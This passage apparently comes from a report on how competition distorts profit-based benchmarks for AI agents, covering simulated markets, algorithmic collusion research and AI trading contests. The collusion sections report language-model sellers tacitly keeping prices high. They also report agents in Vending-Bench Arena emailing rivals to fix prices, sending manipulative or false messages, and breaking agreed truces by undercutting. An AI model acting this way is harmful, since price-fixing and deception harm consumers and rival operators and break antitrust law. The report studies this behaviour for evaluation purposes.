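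Other losses came from fixed costs. Every firm pays at least $400 a day in overhead, or at least $200,000 over 500 days, even if it sells nothing. A firm can reduce its other spending but cannot close down to avoid the overhead. Claude Sonnet 5 and Doubao lost more than $200,000 on average, so they would probably have done better by hardly trading. The rule's loss of $47,300 is easier to attribute to competition, because the same low spending had been profitable elsewhere.

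### Scripted rivals and failing rivals

In Business Arena, the wholesale simulation described earlier, Pan and colleagues have the agent compete with 60 scripted sellers rather than other AI agents. These range from tiny shops with $5,000 to large companies with $1 million. Price leaders aim for 95% of their competitors' median price, liquidators aim for 78%, and premium sellers charge three times their costs. The sellers reprice every day and restock when they run low. They can therefore respond to a price cut by the agent, but they do not learn from defeat or try new strategies.

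This makes Business Arena close to a fixed-market test. Every model was given the same 60 scripts and ran ten times under the same conditions. When Pan and colleagues split the ten runs into two groups of five, the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. The test was still hard, as models lost money in 51% of runs and only four of the 15 kept all their starting capital in every run.

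The scripts also limit what the scores can show about competition. No model took more than 2.5% of the market on average, so each could grow without disturbing the others much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place shows that it could outsell liquidators and price leaders that followed fixed rules, but not what it would earn if it also ran the other 60 shops.

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has twenty different language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, compete as the only retailers in one market. In each round they bid for a supplier's limited stock, and the highest bidders get the goods and pay what they bid. The retailers then set their prices and write an advertising slogan. Each buyer notices only some of the retailers, depending partly on how well their slogans suit that buyer, and buys from the cheapest of these that has the item in stock. Competition among the retailers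 a buyer notices is therefore very close to that in Bertrand's market.

Over six rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 across ten runs, from starting funds of 22,500 (Market-Bench does not use a real currency). Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 26,104. Together, they made just over half of the 20 retailers' combined profit. Most of the others made little, and one, Qwen3 30B-A3B, made nothing because it never submitted a valid bid. The models that obtained stock made most of the profit. Profit had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of demand that a retailer could fill, but only 0.16 with how well its slogans matched the buyers.

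The leading models thus owed part of their profit to rivals that could hardly take part. By the end, only about 40% of the retailers were still active. If a tester replaced the models that bid badly with copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, many more serious bids would be made for the same stock, and the original Gemini would presumably buy less of it at higher prices. Its profit of 36,589 reflects how well it did against this particular group.

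In Market-Bench, profit margins narrowed over the six rounds, even though fewer and fewer retailers took an active part. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to stronger competition reducing the early profits. Higher bids for stock and lower prices for customers would both have that effect. The models also copied one another's slogans, which were varied at first, changed most between the first and second rounds, and were very similar by the last. Any advantage from an original slogan would have been short-lived, since every model could read it in the market history before writing its next one.

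### What the simulated markets leave out

The designers of these markets invented the demand, which largely determines how much money there is to make. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues chose the number of potential purchases a day (690) and how sensitive customers were to price, quality and advertising. With twice as many customers, many of the loss-making firms might have made a profit. The finding that two-thirds of firms lost money is therefore weak evidence of how AI-run firms would do in a real market. Comparisons within the simulation, such as the one between Sol and the rule, depend less on the chosen demand, although Yan and colleagues have not tested whether the rankings would change if demand did.

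Demand also does not respond to the spread of AI. In CEO Arena, customers can be loyal or decide not to buy, but the basic pool of customers stays the same size. Market-Bench's buyers do not remember earlier purchases, so its retailers cannot protect their profits by building a reputation.

Few agents compete in these simulations, usually four in the Vending-Bench Arena, eight in CEO Arena and 20 in Market-Bench. A popular product on a large retail website may have hundreds of sellers. Since profit per seller in Cournot's model keeps falling steeply beyond four sellers, a simulation with four could make competition look much milder than in a crowded market.

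None of the four simulations lets new firms enter in response to high profits. Astra's average profit of $117,000 in CEO Arena would attract imitators in a real market, but Astra never faces more than seven rivals there. Business Arena has scripts that imitate new entrants by discounting heavily until they have taken 50 orders, but the number of sellers does not depend on how profitable the market is. The lack of free entry probably makes the winners' profits too high. The losers' losses may also be too large, because a person who owned a failing firm could close it and keep the remaining cash.

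Small numbers of runs add further uncertainty. When Yan and colleagues repeated the line-ups with the first seed, Sol's average score over its eight line-ups went from $87,000 to $17,000 and then to $67,000. Qwen's went from a loss of $20,000 to a profit of $26,000 and then to a loss of $52,000. Astra came first each time, so the top of the ranking is fairly secure, but the differences between models ranked next to each other often are not. The effects of one model on another are even less certain. Only four of the 56 effects were larger on average than their typical variation from run to run.

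These simulations cannot show how quickly profits would fall in practice either. A firm in CEO Arena can change its prices at most once every seven simulated days, far less often than a real online shop can. The models can react to a rival's price or copy its slogan, but they stay the same throughout the simulated year, and no better model enters the market.

Communication rules also affect how agents compete. Firms in CEO Arena cannot send messages, so they can influence one another only through their actions in the market. Agents in the Vending-Bench Arena can send emails, and some used them to propose fixing prices.

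## AI sellers that keep prices high instead of competing

Rivals erode each other's profits when they compete, but each can earn more if they collude by all keeping their prices high. Collusion is explicit when the sellers agree on a price or divide the customers between them. It is tacit when they have no agreement, but each has learned that cutting its price won't raise its profits because the others will cut theirs too.

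### How prices can stay high without an agreement

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to supply, in an imaginary currency. Every round, each firm sets its price without knowing what the others will charge. The competitive price, at which no firm could gain by changing its price alone, is 1.33 and gives each firm a profit of 0.08 a round. If all four charged 2.05, as a monopolist who owned them would, each would earn 0.20.

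A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 takes many of their customers. Its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. If the market opened only once, every firm would have a reason to cut. In a market that opens every day, the others can see the cut and respond. If they charge 1.33 from the next round on, the first firm earns at most 0.08 a round, compared with 0.20 before the cut. It gained 0.14 in the first round and loses at least 0.12 in each later one, so after two rounds of low prices it is worse off than if it had kept its price at 2.05.

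The firms can keep prices high without exchanging messages. They only need to see one another's prices, expect to meet again, and care enough about profits in later rounds. In this example, a firm does better by cutting its price if it values each round's profit at less than about 54% of the previous round's.

Simple learning programs can learn the same behaviour. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had two Q-learning programs set prices in a two-firm version of this market. A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. As Lee recounts, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other retaliated with low prices for a while, and then both raised their prices again. Economists still dispute how to interpret such results, because a program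 that stops trying low prices too early will also keep its price high, whether or not its rival would retaliate.

Trading programs may also be able to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators using Q-learning kept their profits above the competitive level. Traders would presumably collude by placing smaller orders, so that prices take longer to reflect what the traders know. Their profits would then shrink more slowly than Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies.

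Some evidence also comes from real shops. Assad and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee also describes, studied German petrol stations. Where only two firms competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, since a seller that keeps its price high alone loses customers to its rival.

### Language models as sellers

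Q-learning programs need long and costly training before they can set prices, so some economists doubted that they would collude in practice. Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two of them set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of cooperation or retaliation. The models weren't told how demand worked, but they could see both sellers' recent prices. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

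Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, prices and profits were lower, though still above the competitive level. A tester could therefore raise the agents' scores by rewording a few lines, without changing the model or the market.

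Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. They reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than the original GPT-4.

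High prices could still result from poor management, because an agent that can't work out the best price may charge too much. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, offer evidence against this explanation. Their firms choose how much to produce, as in Cournot's original model, and also how much to invest in lowering their costs. Language models, mainly GPT-4, made close to the best decisions available when their rivals either always produced the competitive amount or chose the most profitable response to the latest results. When the models faced each other, they produced less and the price rose, in some cases to twice the competitive level. (The abstract says 200% above that level, which would be three times.) Their investment decisions stayed close to optimal throughout, so they could still run a firm. They departed from the competitive prediction mainly in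 how much they produced, which affected the shared price.

In markets with more firms, prices returned to the competitive level when Deshpande and Jacobson made only the few largest firms follow the best-response rule. The remaining language models adapted without being told what had changed. Their earlier profits had depended on rivals also holding back from competing.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language models against standard learning algorithms in a Bertrand market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. When the standard algorithms played one another, most eventually pushed prices down close to cost, but those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds. At one price change a minute, that would take between ten weeks and 19 years.

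Language models made money while prices slowly fell, because they adapted faster and undercut algorithms whose prices were still high. This was a real advantage in skill, but most of it disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned.

When Bichler and colleagues had language models compete against one another, the result depended on what the models saw and how they set prices. Agents that saw both sellers' prices from recent rounds and chose a new price every round could keep prices high, even though the products were identical. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds let their prices drift down towards cost. In some mixed pairs, one agent set a very high price, the other learned to charge a little less, and the first occasionally dropped its price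 to collect some sales before raising it again. Both agents' prices stayed above cost but never settled.

### When the sellers differ

Two copies of one model are likely to respond to each other in similar ways, but real sellers have different aims, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether prices stay high when sellers differ in these respects. Most of their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. "Patient" agents were told to maximise long-term profit, and "short-sighted" agents were told to maximise immediate profit.

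| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted language models | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
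| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

A short-sighted seller will cut its price because it gives little weight to later retaliation. A seller with little data on its rival's prices can't reliably detect a price cut, so it can't credibly threaten to retaliate. Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learning programs failed to cooperate because they couldn't interpret the language models' pricing signals.

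The rise from two sellers to three is less odd than it looks, because the maximum possible price increase depends on the number of products. In Lee's version of the market, a monopolist would charge about 31% more than the competitive price with two products and 54% more with four. The 11% increase with four sellers is therefore about a fifth of the possible increase.

Differences between models alone do not seem to stop collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed almost as high as with two equal models, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Lee tested this more widely with the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The four firms used four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Lee ran every such combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

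Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79%, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none because they raised their prices above the monopoly level and lost too many customers. Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets, although the market with all four models was less collusive than the average single-model market.

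The choice of model may explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the fragility that Keppo and colleagues found. If demand is the same in both experiments, a price 11% above the competitive level would give four sellers about 29% of the extra profit. That is close to the 24% that Lee's four DeepSeek sellers captured, and Keppo and colleagues' agents also ran on a DeepSeek model.

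Ranking agents by profit is difficult because the ranking can change with their competitors. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to set the highest price, while the others charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. It therefore earned less than DeepSeek in these markets, although it earned far more when each competed with copies of itself. All the firms had the same costs and equally good products, so the rankings reflected only how each model set prices and responded to its rivals.

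### Price agreements in the vending-machine Arena

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices or output. In the Vending-Bench Arena, agents can also email each other, which makes explicit collusion possible. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years. It flagged 12.6% as threatening, manipulative, false or collusive, and about 21% of those as collusive, which is roughly 70 emails, or three or four per simulated year. The true number of price-fixing proposals may be higher, because a proposal that also contained a false claim counted only as a false claim. Agreements to buy stock together did not count as collusion.

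In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 told a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro that several operators were already discussing prices, and suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business, and neither encouraged nor forbade such deals. A few models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, explicitly proposed collusion in an unusually large share of their own flagged emails.

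Sellers that agree on a price still have an incentive to undercut it. In an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers, as Bertrand's model predicts.

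TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, over all the runs in that round, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts do not give a failure rate without the number of truces each model made. Opus 5 may have broken the most partly because it made the most. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

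Opus 5 broke the most truces but did not finish first. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times reported $11,182 for Opus 5, but Andon Labs' results show that this is its average from solo runs. Opus 5 therefore finished with about 37% less when competing against rivals than when running alone, despite its cartels.

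Newer models do not necessarily collude more. In five Arena runs described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models and also earned less. But it also earned less in the solo test, where it had nobody to collude with, so reduced collusion cannot fully explain its lower earnings.

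By September, the newest Claude Opus model had stopped colluding. Andon Labs ran Opus 5.5 in four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of the three joined a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The three finished with $8,094, $10,530 and $7,930, or about $26,600 in total. July's three agents, a different group that did make agreements, finished with $17,600, so any gains from those agreements were not enough to match the September total.

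Opus 5.5 also finished with about $1,100 more in the Arena than Opus 5 had, but made about $1,900 less when each model ran alone. The higher Arena balance is not enough to conclude that the newer model was better at business, because its rivals and the pricing had also changed. Repeatedly collapsing truces may have led to price wars in July that the agents in September avoided, but the balances cannot show whether this happened.

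### Higher profits without better management

A rising money score is as ambiguous as a falling one, because collusion can raise it by as much as a large improvement in the business. In the Cournot example, four sellers each earned $256 a day by selling 16 units. If each sold only 10, the price would rise from $36 to $60 and each would earn $400 without having found a cheaper supplier or a better product. A seller that halved its unit cost from $20 to $10 would also earn $400 if two of its three rivals had done the same.

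Prices and sales can help separate the two explanations. The colluding seller sells 10 units at $60, while the one with lower costs sells 20 units at $30. A test that reported only the $400 would hide this difference. Prices and sales do not prove collusion, however, since a seller with an original product may also charge a high price and sell few units. A tester would also need to know whether the product and its costs had changed, and how rivals responded when a seller cut its price.

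Suleyman's restated test requires the agent to earn its money legally, which excludes some of these profits but not all. Li and colleagues note that American law treats agreements to fix retail prices as automatically unlawful, so an agent that made its million by agreeing on a minimum price by email would fail. But Lee points out that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. An agent that earned the same money because its rivals had learned not to undercut it might well pass.

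An agent on a large retail site would probably gain little from either kind of collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices were only 3% above the competitive level once there were five patient sellers, and a popular product on a large site may have far more sellers than that. The distortion is likely to be largest in small markets, such as a street with three or four vending machines.

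## Stock-market strategies that lose their returns as others adopt them

Investors copied one another's trading methods long before AI agents existed, and records of share prices go back almost a century. Researchers can therefore apply one trading rule unchanged to every year and see what happened to its returns once other people learned about it.

### Published predictors

Economists have found many features of a share that help predict its return. Small companies' shares, for example, have tended to do better than large companies', and shares that have recently risen have tended to go on rising. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For most of them, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the predictor ranked highest and selling short the fifth that it ranked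 lowest. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls.)

Each of these portfolios works like a reference agent, since it follows the same rule for decades. Before trading costs, the average portfolio returned 0.58% a month (about 7% a year) in the years the original researchers studied, 0.40% a month between the end of those years and publication, and 0.26% a month (about 3% a year) after publication. McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with its own earlier record and estimated that returns fell by 26% once the study period ended and by a total of 58% after publication.

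Copying explains only part of this fall. Researchers who try hundreds of patterns will find some that worked only by luck, and journals are more likely to publish patterns that worked. A lucky pattern stops working when the researcher's data ends, whether or not anyone copies it. McLean and Pontiff estimated the effect of luck from the 26% fall in returns between the end of the data and publication, a gap that averaged nearly five years. This estimate is an upper limit, because some traders had probably read a draft or found the pattern themselves. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a lower limit on the effect of publication.

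The shares a predictor identifies might also earn higher returns because they are riskier. Investors would then keep demanding the extra return after reading about the predictor, so publication would not change it. McLean and Pontiff rejected the hypothesis that the average predictor's returns stayed the same after publication, but they also rejected the hypothesis that those returns disappeared completely.

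After publication, trading activity changed as it would if traders were copying the strategies. Trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers bet more heavily against the ones that the predictor ranked lowest. Portfolios based on the predictor also began to move more closely with those based on other published predictors, probably because the same traders now held both. Returns after publication were higher for predictors that relied on shares with high trading risks or costs, which fits Shleifer and Vishny's account of why traders leave some pricing errors uncorrected.

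Trading also became cheaper over the decades, which could have reduced the returns even without publication. McLean and Pontiff still found a fall of 53% when they compared published and unpublished predictors in the same month. But Interactive Brokers' *LLMs and the Shortening Shelf Life of Copyable Alpha* (2026), a post by a trading-software firm, describes work by Brogaard and colleagues that links most of the fall to periods when shares became much easier to trade. Rivals could still have caused the fall, since cheaper trading lets more of them in, but publication would not have attracted them.

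The same post describes more direct evidence about the cause, from a study by Birru and colleagues. Predictors worked less well for shares followed by analysts who had access to quantitative specialists. When brokerages closed and analysts lost that access, the predictors worked better again. A general fall in trading costs would not easily explain this recovery, because costs would have had to rise again at the same time and only for those shares.

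Publication took time to affect returns. For the first two years after publication, returns were a little over 0.2 percentage points a month below their original level, about the same as shortly before publication. They were about 0.4 points below that level in the third and fourth years, 0.2 points in the fifth, and 0.34 points on average after that. The estimates for single years are imprecise, as the odd recovery in the fifth year suggests. Still, a trader who followed a newly published rule would probably have had similar results from one year to the next, but much worse results a few years later.

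### Shorter opportunities with the same profit

Some profits persist despite competition but go only to faster and faster traders. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 share index. When news moves the price of one, the other takes a moment to catch up, and a trader who is quick enough can profit from the gap by arbitrage.

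The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. The number of opportunities rose and fell with how much the market was moving, rather than falling steadily as traders became faster. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one pair of investments was worth about $75 million a year to the traders who exploited it.

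Faster traders could not compete this profit away because they did nothing to stop the price gap from opening. A price in Chicago can still jump before anyone in New York hears about it, and being faster only helps a trader reach the outdated price before the others. By contrast, traders who buy early on a published predictor push the price up, which leaves a smaller pricing error for the next month.

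A program that took 50 milliseconds to respond could have caught more than half of these opportunities in 2005 and very few in 2011. Its profit would have fallen almost to zero, even though the program worked as well as before and the total profit available to traders had not fallen. The program's accounts alone would not show whether the opportunities had disappeared or faster rivals were taking them.

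The winners also spent some of their gains on speed. Budish and colleagues describe a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. Costs like these could lower a fast trader's score even if its trading gains stayed the same.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later identified the losers of these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, using messages sent to the London exchange, which include failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses, so even the best of them often arrived too late.

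An exchange could remove much of this advantage by changing its rules. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges process orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders compete on price and a lead of a few milliseconds rarely matters. The fastest firms would then earn much less from these races, even though they would be as fast as before.

### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

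In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) come closest to documenting this loss of returns for an AI strategy. They gave GPT-4 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They used one fixed version of the model, whose training data ended in September 2021, so that data should not have included the later price movements.

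On 93% of days, shares whose overnight headlines GPT-4 rated as good had outperformed those with headlines it rated as bad by the time the market opened. Nobody could profit from this move by reading the headlines, because prices had already changed when trading began. But prices often kept moving in the same direction for another day or two. Buying the shares with good news at the opening, selling short those with bad news, and closing both positions at the end of the day returned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

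The strategy became less successful over time. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured its performance with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe investment by how much returns vary. An annual ratio of 1 is good for most investors. The last column of the table gives one standard error, a measure of how far luck typically moves the result. It is approximated as 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, a rule of thumb for annual Sharpe ratios.

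| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

The ratio fell by about four-fifths, although the AI model and its instructions stayed the same. Lopez-Lira and Tang had predicted such a fall. In their model of the market, traders who use the same AI push the opening price closer to its eventual level, which leaves less for each of them to gain. They note that use of language models grew rapidly over the same period, but they call the evidence only suggestive. They did not observe who was trading or why.

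The dates only partly fit this explanation. Most investors had no access to ChatGPT until OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, but the ratio for that year was already far below its level in late 2021. Earlier models were available, and Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds and other asset managers began using generative AI more in 2022, but these early users seem unlikely to have caused the whole of the first drop. Much of it may be due to luck, because the starting figure comes from a single quarter. Luck alone could also produce a difference about as large as the one between 2022 and 2023. The difference between the first and last periods is roughly twice its standard error, so the decline is probably real, but its size and timing are uncertain.

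Lopez-Lira and Tang acknowledge that changing market conditions could have contributed. GPT-4's training data may also have included events from shortly after its stated cutoff, which would have raised its early results. They checked this by comparing it with GPT-3.5 and found that GPT-4 did better in the later part of the period, the opposite of what such a leak would cause.

Returns also depend heavily on trading costs. With no costs, the strategy would have returned around 700% over the whole period. A cost of 0.05% for each purchase and sale reduces this to a little over 300%, and a cost of 0.2% removes the profit. Two agents that read every headline identically could therefore get very different results on a money-earning test if one had a cheaper broker.

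AI also makes it easier for new rivals to enter. According to KSL's *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest*, the hedge fund WorldQuant reported that registrations for its 2026 quantitative research contest had almost doubled in a year, as AI helped more students build trading models. Some of the contestants will presumably go on to trade, though more contestants do not necessarily mean more money traded on the same patterns.

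### Traders that spoil one another's learning

In the examples so far, rivals lowered an agent's profit without changing the agent. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, found that rivals can also prevent an agent from learning to trade well. Their traders use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that bring higher rewards. Each trader receives the price of one stock and public information about it, then divides its money between that stock and a safe investment. Its reward is the return it earns.

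Gufler and colleagues based the simulated market on data for ten large American companies, and the traders' own orders moved prices. They compared the learning programs with ideal traders who knew exactly how prices formed. The table shows the average return per period in four of their nine settings. The AI returns are calculated from the gaps they report.

| Number of traders | Their combined money, as a share of the company's value | Ideal traders | AI traders |
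|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

Even ideal traders earn a lower return when they have more money, for the same reason large funds do. When the same money is divided among five ideal traders, ordinary competition reduces their return further, from 2.2% to 1.2%. The AI traders' return falls more when their money is divided. One AI trader with 10% of the company's value to invest roughly breaks even, while five sharing that amount lose 1.8% per period.

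During training, each program buys random amounts to find out what works. These purchases move the price, so the other programs get good and bad returns unrelated to their own decisions. To measure this effect, Gufler and colleagues trained one program alongside ideal traders and another alongside programs that were also experimenting. They tested both against the same AI opponents, which had stopped experimenting. With five traders and 10% of the company's value, the program that had trained with ideal traders earned 2.8% more per period.

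In the same setting, the total gap between ideal and AI traders was about 3 percentage points. Gufler and colleagues attribute 2.9 points to the difficulty of learning to respond well even to opponents that have stopped experimenting, and 1 point to the opponents' experiments during training. AI opponents also left more profit for others to take than ideal traders would have, which reduced the gap by 0.9 points.

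Collusion cannot explain these results, because the programs could not see past trades and so had no way to reward or punish one another. An agent trained this way would still trade badly in a market without rivals, so its low score would partly reflect a real lack of capability. The finding applies to agents that learn by trial and error in the market. A language model that finished its training before it started trading would not be affected in the same way, though it might still draw the wrong lessons from its recent trades.

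### The claim of an 18-month half-life

Traders call a return above what the market pays for the same risk "alpha". Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put a number on how much faster AI makes it disappear. They conclude that a typical trading signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. Their formula is

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which a signal would fade without AI and δ is the extra rate due to AI. They set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months, slightly less than the five years at the lower end of their own range. To bring it down to 18 months, δ has to be about 0.027, more than twice θ.

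The size of δ follows from Meng and Chen's assumptions that 70% of institutions use AI to produce trading signals and that the systems' signals have a correlation of 0.6. They check the theory against simulations of portfolios, hedge-fund returns and a market crash, adjusted to resemble real data. Nobody has yet tracked real signals and seen them lose half their value in 18 months. If the systems' signals were less correlated than Meng and Chen assume, the same formula would give a longer half-life.

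The 58-month half-life for the years before AI is also less well supported than it looks. Meng and Chen take it from McLean and Pontiff, who did not estimate a half-life and wrote that they knew of no theory of how long the decline should take. The published predictors in McLean and Pontiff's data lost a bit more than half their return within a few years of publication and then kept most of the rest. With a steady 58-month half-life, they would have kept only about a quarter after ten years. It is plausible that AI speeds up copying, but the 18-month figure is an untested prediction.

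### More skilled fund managers, unchanged returns

In *Scale and Skill in Active Management* (2015), Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor found a real case of capability rising while scores stayed flat. They studied American funds whose managers choose shares in the hope of beating the market, from 1979 to 2011. As these funds grew to hold a larger part of the stock market, each one found it harder to do well. Pástor and colleagues estimated the size of this effect and used it to separate a fund's skill from the competition it faced. In simplified form,

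return above the market = skill − loss due to competition from other funds

Suppose the average manager's skill adds 1% a year to returns and competition reduces them by 1%. Ten years later, skill adds 2%, but the industry has grown and competition reduces returns by 2%. The average fund matches the market in both years, so someone who looked only at returns would conclude that managers had not improved.

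Pástor and colleagues found a similar pattern. The average fund became more skilled over time, but the industry also grew, which kept performance from improving. Because they treat each fund's skill as fixed, they attribute the gain in skill to new funds that were more skilled than the existing ones. A typical fund's returns also got worse as it aged, like the lamp seller's in the earlier example. They explain this decline by the arrival of better rivals.

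This is the closest parallel to comparing AI agents by their profits in different years. If each generation of agents is better than the last but competes with others of its own generation, average profits could stay level for years while capability rises. The parallel is not exact, because nobody can observe a manager's skill directly. Pástor and colleagues infer it from returns, and their estimate depends on measuring the effect of competition correctly. Testers of AI agents have an advantage, since they can keep an old agent and run it beside a new one.

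Berk and van Binsbergen, in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), avoid part of the problem by changing the score. They multiply the money a fund manages by the return it earns above the market before fees:

money extracted from the market = fund size × (return before fees − market return)

The two managers in the earlier example based on Berk and Green's theory both beat the market by 1.5 percentage points before fees, so they look equally good by percentage return. The new measure gives $7.5 million a year for the more skilled manager, who runs the larger fund, and $3 million for the other.

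Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year, and that differences between funds persisted for up to ten years. These findings are much better evidence of lasting skill than percentage returns had provided. The amount extracted is measured relative to the market, so a fund that gains 20% when every other investor does too has extracted nothing.

Suleyman's test scores agents in dollars, but each starts with the same $100,000, so ranking them by dollars earned is the same as ranking them by percentage return. Suppose one agent can double $100,000 but can't invest any more profitably, while another can earn 20% on $10 million. The first gains $100,000 and the second $2 million. If both had only $100,000, the first would probably win. A test based on money extracted would have to let each agent decide how much capital to use.

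Even then, the score would depend on the market, because the money a manager extracts falls when rivals find the same opportunities, just as a percentage return does. Berk and van Binsbergen's measure is better for comparing managers who work at the same time than for comparing one generation of managers with the next.

### Trading contests between AI models

Several organisations have given AI models real money to trade with. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances. Qwen3 Max came first with $12,231, DeepSeek finished with $10,489, and the other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. GPT-5 came last with $4,126.

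These results depended heavily on when the contest ended. A week before the end, two of the models had doubled their money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. If the contest had stopped then, AI trading would have looked very promising.

Nof1 later gave eight models $10,000 each to trade American technology shares in four two-week contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only six of the 32 results. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest where models were told how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Awesome Capital's *Wall Street Keeps Testing AI Traders, But Most Are Still Underperforming* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article, cites the blog Flat Circle's count of 11 public contests. At least one model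 made money in each contest, but the median model did so in only two.

Two weeks is far too short to identify a good trader. Suppose a skilled trader has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and an unskilled one has a ratio of zero. If returns follow a bell curve, the skilled trader has about a 58% chance of being ahead after two weeks, compared with 50% for the unskilled one. A tester would need about four years of results before the skilled trader's average return was likely to be two standard errors above zero. In a contest among eight models, one will often do well by luck alone.

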